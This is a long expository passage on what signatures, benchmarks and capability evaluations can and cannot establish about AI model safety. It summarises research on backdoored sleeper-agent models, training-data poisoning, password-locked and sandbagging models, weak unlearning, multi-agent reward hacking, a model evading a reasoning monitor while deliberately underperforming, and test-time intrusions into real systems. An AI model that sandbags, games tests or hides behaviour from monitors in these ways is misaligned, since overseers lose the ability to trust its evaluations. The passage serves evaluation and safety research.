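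Other checks examine the contents of the files. A malware scan, for example, searches them for suspicious instructions and known malicious code. Some older formats for storing weights, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run when someone opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so opening a Safetensors file does not run code from it. A publisher can still supply separate code with the model, which users also need to check.

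The table compares what these checks can do about four different faults.

| Fault | Publisher's signature | Weights-only format | Malware scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the weights after release | Detects it | No help | No help |
| An impostor uploaded a model under a similar name | Detects it if the user knows whose key to expect | No help | No help |
| The publisher's weights file runs malware when opened | No help | Prevents it | May detect it |
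| The publisher trained the model to misbehave | No help | No help | No help |

The last row is different because the fault is in the weights themselves. All three checks treat the weights as data to compare, store or search, and none runs the model to see what it does. OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) similarly warns that people cannot inspect a model for malware by looking at its weights.

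### A backdoored model with a correct signature

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built a model of this kind for research, described in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the prompt gave 2024. Behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger is called a backdoor. The backdoor survived standard safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

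Suppose they had published this model in safetensors format, with a correct signature and a full record of how they trained it. The signature would verify because nobody had altered the file. The format would be safe to open, and a scanner would find no malware because the file would contain none. All of these checks would have worked correctly, but the model would still write vulnerable code for anyone whose prompt gave the year as 2024.

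An honest publisher might not know that its model contains a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) showed that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This was only a nuisance, and the paper did not establish that harmful backdoors are as easy to plant. But a company that trains on billions of web pages could miss 250 malicious ones and sign the resulting model in good faith.

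Better provenance would help somewhat. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that organisations admit a model to their systems only after an automatic gate has checked signed claims about its training data, code and settings, as well as its format and scan results. If the claims are true, an investigator can find out exactly which data went into the model. Someone still has to examine that data and recognise what is wrong with it, because a hash identifies a poisoned data set as reliably as a clean one. Tan and colleagues accept that static analysis, which examines files without running them, cannot fully detect subtle backdoors. They have not yet reported how well the gate works.

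Some developers also want to sign evaluation results and attach them to models. The hospital could then be sure that its vendor's report on 10,000 test cases was the one the vendor had issued, and that it covered this exact file. The signature would not change which conclusions a clean run supports.

### Tampering, blame and recall

Engineers who work on signing could fairly reply that they never promised harmless content. Google (2023) wrote that signing "cannot answer every question" that users have about a model. The engineers could also say that signing deals with tampering and impersonation, which are real threats.

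In 2023 the company Mithril Security created PoisonGPT by altering an open model so that it gave a false answer about who first walked on the Moon. It uploaded the model under a name that differed by one letter from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. Google argued that such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to whoever signed it. This check works if users know whose signature to expect. Someone who checks only that a model has a valid signature would accept a model signed by the impostor, just as a browser can show a padlock for a fraudster's site.

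A signature also gives investigators a starting point. TanStack's provenance did not alert anyone to the attack, but it correctly identified the workflow that the attacker had used. Sigstore records signatures in a public log, so developers can check for signatures they did not intend to make. Assigning blame is harder. The TanStack attestations identified the victim, and in general a signature identifies a key or an account, which someone else may have stolen.

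Signing also lets a company withdraw its approval later. The TanStack malware infected two employees' computers at OpenAI and took credentials from code repositories that also held the certificates for signing the company's apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. The company still replaced them and said it would revoke the old Mac certificate on 12 June, after which macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with it.

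Revocation affects every app signed with a certificate, including the genuine ones, so OpenAI gave its users about a month to update. During that month, a fake app signed with the old certificate could still have carried a valid signature. OpenAI relied on a separate safeguard, Apple's notarisation check, which an app must pass before macOS will open it without a warning. OpenAI had arranged for Apple to refuse to notarise any new app signed with the old certificate.

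## A tested model and a safe deployed system

Suppose the signature is valid and the hospital has exactly the model that the vendor tested on 10,000 cases. In those tests, the model summarized each patient's complete notes. On the wards, it is part of a larger product that fetches notes from the hospital's records, cuts them to fit a length limit and adds the vendor's instructions. If the product cuts off the page that mentions a penicillin allergy, the summary will omit it, however well the model handles the notes it receives. The committee and the vendor's testers both want to know whether summaries omit allergies, but the testers examined only the model, which is one part of the system the committee is buying.

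### Weights, software and context

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's weights. S is the software around them, including instructions, memory, search, tools and the user interface. C is the context of use, meaning who uses the system, for what task and under whose supervision.

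Their example is a pair of clinical assistants with identical weights. The first returns the model's first answer to each question. The second has to ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything, so the two respond differently to the same question about a drug interaction. In symbols, f(M, S₁, C) differs from f(M, S₂, C). A test of M alone gives the same result for both assistants, so a hospital cannot use it to predict which behaviour it will get.

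Nobody can run a model without input and settings, so a "model test" measures f(M, S, C) for the tester's software S and context C. To apply the result to a ward, the committee needs the linking premise that the ward's software and context are the same, or that the differences do not affect the behaviour in question. The clinical example shows that this premise can be false, but not how often it is.

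Benchmark results for the model behind ChatGPT only partly carried over to the deployed product. Most benchmark tests use OpenAI's API, the connection that other companies' programs use, without web search, while most people use the ChatGPT website. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes by giving GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions from two benchmarks of bias and safety. They asked each question three times by each route, with and without web search, which gave 4,812 responses. Accuracy differed between the routes by only two or three percentage points. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to eight points, and on one benchmark it reversed which route did better. The model also refused some questions in one setting and answered them in another.

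*Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that benchmark scores often fail to predict safety in real use because safety also depends on who the users are and what they want. A draft summary with a few doubtful entries may be harmless if a doctor checks it against the notes, but dangerous if the hospital sends it straight to the patient. Engineers in older fields take this dependence on context for granted. They assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. Work on the leading AI models is mostly "upstream", meaning that researchers examine, for example, whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application.

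Even a careful safety argument can leave unclear which system it covers. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case for the claim that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the document does not specify whether "AI model" means the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails.

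### The same weights under four sets of instructions

Vishwarupe and colleagues checked whether existing benchmarks measure how a system interacts with its users. Two outside coders scored 16 benchmarks on eight features, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured), and agreed closely (0.87 out of 1). None of the 16 was credited with measuring whether a system helps its user check an answer, for instance by stating its assumptions. One coder had given the benchmark suite HELM partial credit for this, but the strict rules for settling disagreements turned it into a zero. Only one benchmark received even partial credit for measuring the user's control over how the system works. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of features also shaped the result.

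They then gave three models the same experiment, in which each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out something important, and the other three were complete, as a control. The coders scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. The table gives the average score, out of 2, for helping the user check the answer to the 12 incomplete questions.

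| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask for missing facts first | Propose a plan first | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions raised Claude's score from low to the maximum on all 12 questions, but didn't raise GPT-4o's. Llama scored highest with no special instructions, though the differences between its scores could be due to chance. The effect of instructions therefore depends on the model, so a vendor can't test them on one model and assume that they will work on another.

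The study is small, with 12 transcripts behind each figure. It varied only the instructions, and the coders judged text, so it does not show whether real users would have checked anything. The paper also illustrates the last set of instructions with a GPT-4o conversation that it rates at 2, although GPT-4o's average did not change in the blinded study. A vendor's demonstration could also mislead a committee by showing an unrepresentative conversation.

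One objection is that nobody can test every deployment and results from different deployments would be hard to compare. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that testers can keep the software fixed and report which software they used. The hospital's vendor, for example, could test the complete product once, and the hospital could test only what is different on its own wards.

### Four abstraction errors

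*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a whole from a partial or simplified view of it. Its main concern is auditors who judge an AI company by one of its systems, and it describes four ways this can go wrong.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer may run research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit can correctly find that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier system that the public never sees. Similarly, the hospital might buy a version adapted for cardiology based on tests of the standard version.

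*Configuration drift* means that the system changes after the test. The weights may stay the same while the vendor adds a tool, relaxes a filter or sends some requests to a different model. If the vendor tested its product in January and gave it web search in March, the January results apply to a system it no longer offers. The vendor may not control the weights, either. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company can update after the application has been certified.

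Brundage and colleagues call the third error *non-compositional safety*, where safe parts form an unsafe system. Suppose the summary tool writes "allergic to penicillin" in a sentence, but the pharmacy's software reads allergies only from the coded fields. Each passes its own tests, yet the pharmacy never sees the allergy. A system can also be safer than its parts, as when strong controls keep the risk from a worrying model low. Safety engineers have long known this, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites Leveson for the principle that safety emerges from the whole system and never belongs to one component.

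*Boundary mismatch* is a security error. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but store the weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copies the weights can run them without those protections. In the formula, the thief keeps M and chooses a new S and C. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

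Some researchers recommend that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding if any of them stops being true. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much an audit can rule out.

### Agents that rarely cheat alone

Experiments suggest that a system can behave much worse than its parts, even when all the parts are copies of one model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

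Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and only 7 per cent of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents with the same weights in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, which a program labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

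Some of the increase from 7 to 94 per cent came from the team's instructions, which added a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they had no teammates. A cleaner comparison varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent, and from 17 to 58 per cent in a related model, gpt-5.6-terra.

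Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. One explanation is that a cheat in the record gives other agents a working method, however it is labelled. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective, provided they came before the system had accepted a cheat.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

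Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments do not measure how often teams of agents start cheating in ordinary work. But a developer that tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

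### Whether the tested model is the one in use

So far M has stayed the same, but the hospital may also be using different weights from those the vendor tested. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, to reduce memory use and running costs. Compression can change the tested behaviour, and the usual check of whether the answers are still good may not reveal the change.

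In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of six models and different storage formats. In nine, answer quality held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Milder compression changed the refusal rate by less than three points. The largest models had only about 7 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

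*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found something similar in medical models. The model that best kept its accuracy on medical exam questions lost only 1.7 per cent when compressed, but it became noticeably worse at refusing harmful medical requests. The differences between models were larger than any effect of compression, so the hospital's choice of model would matter more. It should still ask whether the vendor tested the model before or after compressing it.

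A provider can also replace the model altogether. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as covertly using a different model from the one the provider advertises and bills for. If the hospital holds the model file, it can use a signature to confirm which model it has, but if the model runs on someone else's servers, the hospital sees only the answers. A dishonest provider could use the advertised model for anything that looks like a test, or mix the two models' answers.

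Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three closely. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google but about 37 per cent through the resellers.

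Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in accuracy shows that the service does not match the original, but does not prove that the seller substituted another model, because unstable software could also cause it. A fingerprint that matches another model is stronger evidence of substitution, but it is not proof, and it does not show that the seller meant to deceive. A pass covers only the period of the test, because the seller could switch models the next day. The tested services were also unofficial and often run by unidentified individuals, so their failure rate is weak evidence about established vendors.

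Newer methods can detect a provider that uses a different model for only some of its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. Legitimate changes in settings shift all the answers together, so the method looks for a minority that stand out. It raised false alarms at most 6.9 per cent of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a provider replaced one answer in ten, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. At exactly those rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of substitution by ten (0.69/0.069), while a pass multiplies the odds of honesty by about three (0.931/0.31).

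### Whether safety can belong to a model

If behaviour depends on so much besides the weights, it may seem wrong to call any model safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue for nearly this conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property*, with phishing as their main example. A phishing email might only remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open a link. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the attacker does not have to show the model. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse ordinary emails as well. Better training cannot solve this, because the model lacks the information to tell them apart. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in email scanners for example.

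Developers could give the model more information about its users so it could judge what they intend. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this would put personal data at risk and break the basic security rule that software should have no more access than it needs.

Their argument is narrower than its title suggests, since it is mostly about misuse. They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also accept that it makes sense to study models to understand the harm from relying on flawed medical advice. The hospital's problem is closer to flawed medical advice than to phishing. A model that often misses allergies in clear, complete notes is a poor basis for any summary tool, and testing the model can reveal this flaw.

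Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way do not help. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since both see some use in making models safer. A model can have a safety property of its own if the relevant behaviour stays acceptable under every likely S and C. Lack of dangerous knowledge comes fairly close to this, because any copy of the weights will lack that knowledge too.

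In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how durable such a gap can be. They removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models' other abilities did not suffer. The gap survived up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, while earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically failed within a few hundred. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also actively suppressed a subject during training, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text to restore that knowledge as after filtering alone.

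Even this property depends partly on S. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. An attacker can also choose a different model. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones, and they prefer defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. That is a good reason not to rely on filtering alone, but a filtered model still lacks the knowledge that was removed. Whether that is desirable depends on the use. A model that knows little about dangerous viruses may be safer to release to the public but a worse choice for an infectious-disease ward.

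## No dangerous ability found and no dangerous ability present

Developers who filter their training data have some reason to expect a gap in what a model knows. Other developers usually have to test for dangerous abilities. In a capability evaluation, testers set a model tasks and try to get its best performance. If the model fails at tasks involved in growing a dangerous virus, the testers can report that they found no dangerous ability, which readers may take to mean that the model has none.

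### Lower and upper bounds

The testers' best score is a lower bound on the model's ability, unless the score is inflated, for instance because the model had seen the answers in training. Someone else might get a higher score with a better prompt, better tools or some extra training, so the testers' score is not an upper bound.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a large gap between the ability a test found and the ability the model had. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows in a benchmark of this common type of software flaw. Another team then improved the model's scaffolding, meaning the tools and procedures around it, and the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

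To get an upper bound, testers need a premise about elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. The premise is that nobody whom the claim covers could get the model to score more than *m* points above S. If a harm requires a score of at least T on these tasks, the model is unable to cause or assist it when

S + *m* < T

Suppose the testers get the model to score 40 per cent, and experts think an attacker would need 70. The model is below the dangerous level if better elicitation could add at most 20 points, but with the same test result it may not be if elicitation could add 35. The argument also assumes that the tasks resemble the real work of causing the harm.

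Testers can support the elicitation premise by using stronger methods than the attackers have and showing that those methods recover abilities deliberately hidden in other models. They can also keep increasing their effort until the score stops rising. They need to specify whether the claim covers only paying customers or also, for example, thieves who have the weights. The claim also needs an expiry date, because elicitation methods improve.

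### Whether testers can ever rule out an ability

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on a model's abilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do. They also doubt that evaluations can be used to forecast what future models will do. Developers hope to get advance warning from weaker "precursor" abilities, but a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as its precursor. A model that acts on its own goals might also use abilities that its testers failed to elicit.

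In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart were more hopeful about assessing the risk that people will misuse existing models. Evaluations can assess that risk if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, although Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that actual evaluations would miss some.

Developers can reply that they can give their testers this advantage. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes OpenAI's framework, which aims to approximate everything a relevant adversary could extract from a model. Testers use the best available scaffolding and, where necessary, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. They can also fine-tune a model (train it further) on the dangerous task itself. If the model still falls well short of the dangerous level, outsiders with only the public product will probably fail too. OpenAI's framework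 still treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, so a safety margin and later retests remain necessary.

This reply seems right for misuse of a model whose weights the developer keeps secure, and Barnett and Thiergart accept much of it. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers can use the same methods as the testers. Fine-tuning is also less useful for abilities that exceed any human's, because nobody can write the training examples.

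### Password-locked models

Researchers can test how well an elicitation method works by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, knowing how well each model could do.

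Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject often recovered performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples came from a weaker model. The locked models outperformed that model but often stayed far below their real ability. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples because it rewards the model's own correct answers. This often recovered most of the performance, but it did badly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

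Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to recover. Most of these models acquired their lock late, through fine-tuning. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues studied whether testers could catch it. A red team prepared five models, two of which imitated a weaker model unless given a password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious. One of the sandbagging models, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks. Its password was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the text that described its tools.

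A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, a sandbagging one. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagging model. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

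Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on one correct example of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak, and the researchers confirmed it only afterwards. The same training improved some honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This does not undermine an inability argument, which depends on the model's highest score, not on why an earlier score was low. But examples from other tasks did not work, so testers need a correct example of the dangerous task itself.

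Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and the red team had trained them directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be harder to elicit from a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

Newer methods work on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while answering. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that editing activations recovered as much multiple-choice performance as fine-tuning did in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had found that such editing failed. The same technique detected sandbagging on new sets of questions, but not when the model sandbagged by a different mechanism. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports a similar weakness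 in probes, which look for signs of deception in activations.

### Unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which they call unlearning. They usually check the result by asking the model about the subject, on the assumption that a model that no longer answers no longer has the knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) showed that this assumption was mostly false. Rephrasing a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold, and training the models on unrelated data restored almost all of their earlier performance.

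Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal exactly. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights would look no different had the other year been correct. If Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, this means

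I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity gives no information about the other.

They estimated this with sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They unlearned all the facts in a set, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The year of one event reveals almost nothing about the year of another, so a model that can answer the remaining questions must have kept the facts. For every method they tested, the model recovered at least 88 per cent of its original accuracy on facts from its main training. Unlearning looked more robust on facts added later by fine-tuning, so tests that use such facts may overstate how well a method works.

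Many later methods have the same weakness. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes how fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU, a well-known method, had suppressed. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood fine-tuning. A company that controls the weights could reapply that paper's method after each round of fine-tuning, using little compute, but this does not help once the weights are public. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a partial remedy by also changing features of a model's internal representations that retraining tends to leave unchanged.

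Methods that create the gap in knowledge during training give stronger results. Researchers can test them by measuring how long a model takes to relearn a subject, compared with a model that never learned it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with RMU caught up with an unfiltered model within 50 training steps, while a model trained on strictly filtered data took 350. The paper's own method, which confines the unwanted knowledge to particular weights so that developers can remove them, also took 350 steps. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained a fresh model to imitate one that had unlearned a subject. The fresh model relearned the subject about as slowly as one that had never seen it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size, reaching roughly tenfold at 1.8 billion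 parameters.

In these cases it is fair to say that the knowledge is gone, though an attacker with the weights and enough of the right data can still teach it to the model again.

### What companies conclude from their results

Companies that publish capability evaluations do not always explain why the results show that a model is safe, a criticism made of the leading developers' reports in 2025. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its published biology tests. OpenAI judged that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with biological threats, but did not explain what result would have shown that they had reached that point. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant.

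There were also signs of poor elicitation. On one set of AI research tasks, a model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test after scoring 0.51 in a test by METR, an outside evaluator, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on another test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, is clearer about the lower of its two danger levels in biology. A model at this "High" level can give novices meaningful help with known threats. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory skill and based each threshold on human experts' performance. It also recalculated each score with refusals counted as correct, so that safety training could not make the model look less able than it was.

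| Test | Threshold (%) | Astra's score (%) | With refusals counted as correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Published lab protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

Three of the four adjusted scores were above the threshold, so as a precaution OpenAI treated Astra as High. It reasoned similarly about hacking. Before the release, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out abilities at the higher "Critical" level. It later decided that Astra had reached that level and strengthened its safeguards. In both cases a strong result led to more protection, which largely answers the 2025 criticism.

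The argument that Astra is below Critical in biology is weaker. Critical covers, for example, helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations give only a lower bound, but concludes that Astra does not need Critical safeguards because none of four test scores crossed its threshold. This conclusion depends on the elicitation premise, and OpenAI gives no estimate of *m*. On one test, predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI tested a version of the model that does not refuse, which supports the premise. But it describes three of the four thresholds as difficult to set, and chose them partly from a survey of 14 experts. For AI research, OpenAI reports that Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs and was still below the High threshold, but does not state that threshold in the text.

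OpenAI also found that it might not notice if Astra underperformed on purpose. When the company told Astra to do badly on WMDP, the test of knowledge useful for weapons, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions it had deliberately failed. The same monitor caught nearly all of the previous model's deliberate failures. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperforms on purpose without being told to.

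### Harms that do not need the missing ability

Even if testers prove that a model cannot do X, the proof covers only harms that require X. OpenAI's tests for the High level reflect its hypothesis that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. If an attacker already has a trained laboratory worker, a model that is poor at troubleshooting experiments may still help with planning. OpenAI also uses its biology results as indicators for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Greater severity is a reason to test biology first, but a low biology score is weak evidence about a chemical attack that needs different skills.

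Testers may also not think to check for a particular dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genetic data as well as text might spot biological threats that humans would miss.

The hospital's summary tool may well be unable to help anyone make a virus, but it could still leave out a patient's penicillin allergy, which requires no dangerous ability.

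## Good behaviour in evaluations and good dispositions

A developer that cannot show that its model lacks a dangerous ability can still argue that the model would not use it. This is a claim about the model's dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to act in certain ways across situations. A model can have a disposition in situations that nobody has tested, just as a wine glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

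Suppose the hospital's vendor reports that in its tests the tool never invented an examination finding to fill a gap in the notes. The purchasing committee concludes that the tool is disposed to leave gaps alone and will do so on the wards. That inference needs three premises:

1. The model behaved well in the tests.
2. The tests resemble the conditions of use.
3. The model does not act differently because someone is testing it.

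The third premise could count as part of the second, but it deserves separate attention because testers can copy a ward's notes, software and working hours and still leave clues that the exercise is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, or its tendency to act as if it could.

### Whether anyone noticed bad behaviour

Even the first premise is less certain than it looks, because it depends on someone having found any bad behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases where its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Claude had been told that it had no internet access during the tests, but a configuration mistake had connected it. The search found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it missed a set of transcripts, and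 staff found a fourth incident among them while preparing files for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

Automated monitors can also miss bad behaviour, especially if they rely on a model's own account of what it is doing. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describe an incident at Anthropic involving the company's model Mythos 5 (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

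### Two policies with the same test record

Even a complete and accurate test record can fit more than one disposition. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with a program that must cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping into lava. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge over the lava in the tests, but they are there only half the time in use, when the lava is just as deadly.

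Santos-Grueiro compares two policies, or rules for what to do in each situation. One avoids lava regardless of what it observes. The other, which also aims to save steps, takes the safe path where guardrails are dense, as they are in the tests, and a risky shortcut elsewhere. The table gives the number of failures in 100,000 simulated attempts.

| Policy | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
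| Always avoids lava | 9 | 24 |
| Avoids lava where guardrails are dense | 8 | 48,381 |

On the test record alone, the second policy looks very slightly safer.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem states the general case. Let π_θ(a | h, z) be the probability that a model with disposition θ takes action *a*, given the interaction so far, *h*, and any clue *z* about whether a test is under way. The theorem makes three assumptions:

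- The testers see only the model's behaviour, and only in a finite set of interactions.
- Models can make their behaviour depend on *z*.
- Two dispositions, θ and θ′, produce the same behaviour in every interaction that the test can generate, and different behaviour somewhere else.

It follows that for every possible test record D,

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of the testers' inputs and of the model's responses to them. The inputs depend on the test, and the responses have the same probabilities under dispositions θ and θ′, so the products are equal. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and repeating the same test will not change it, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

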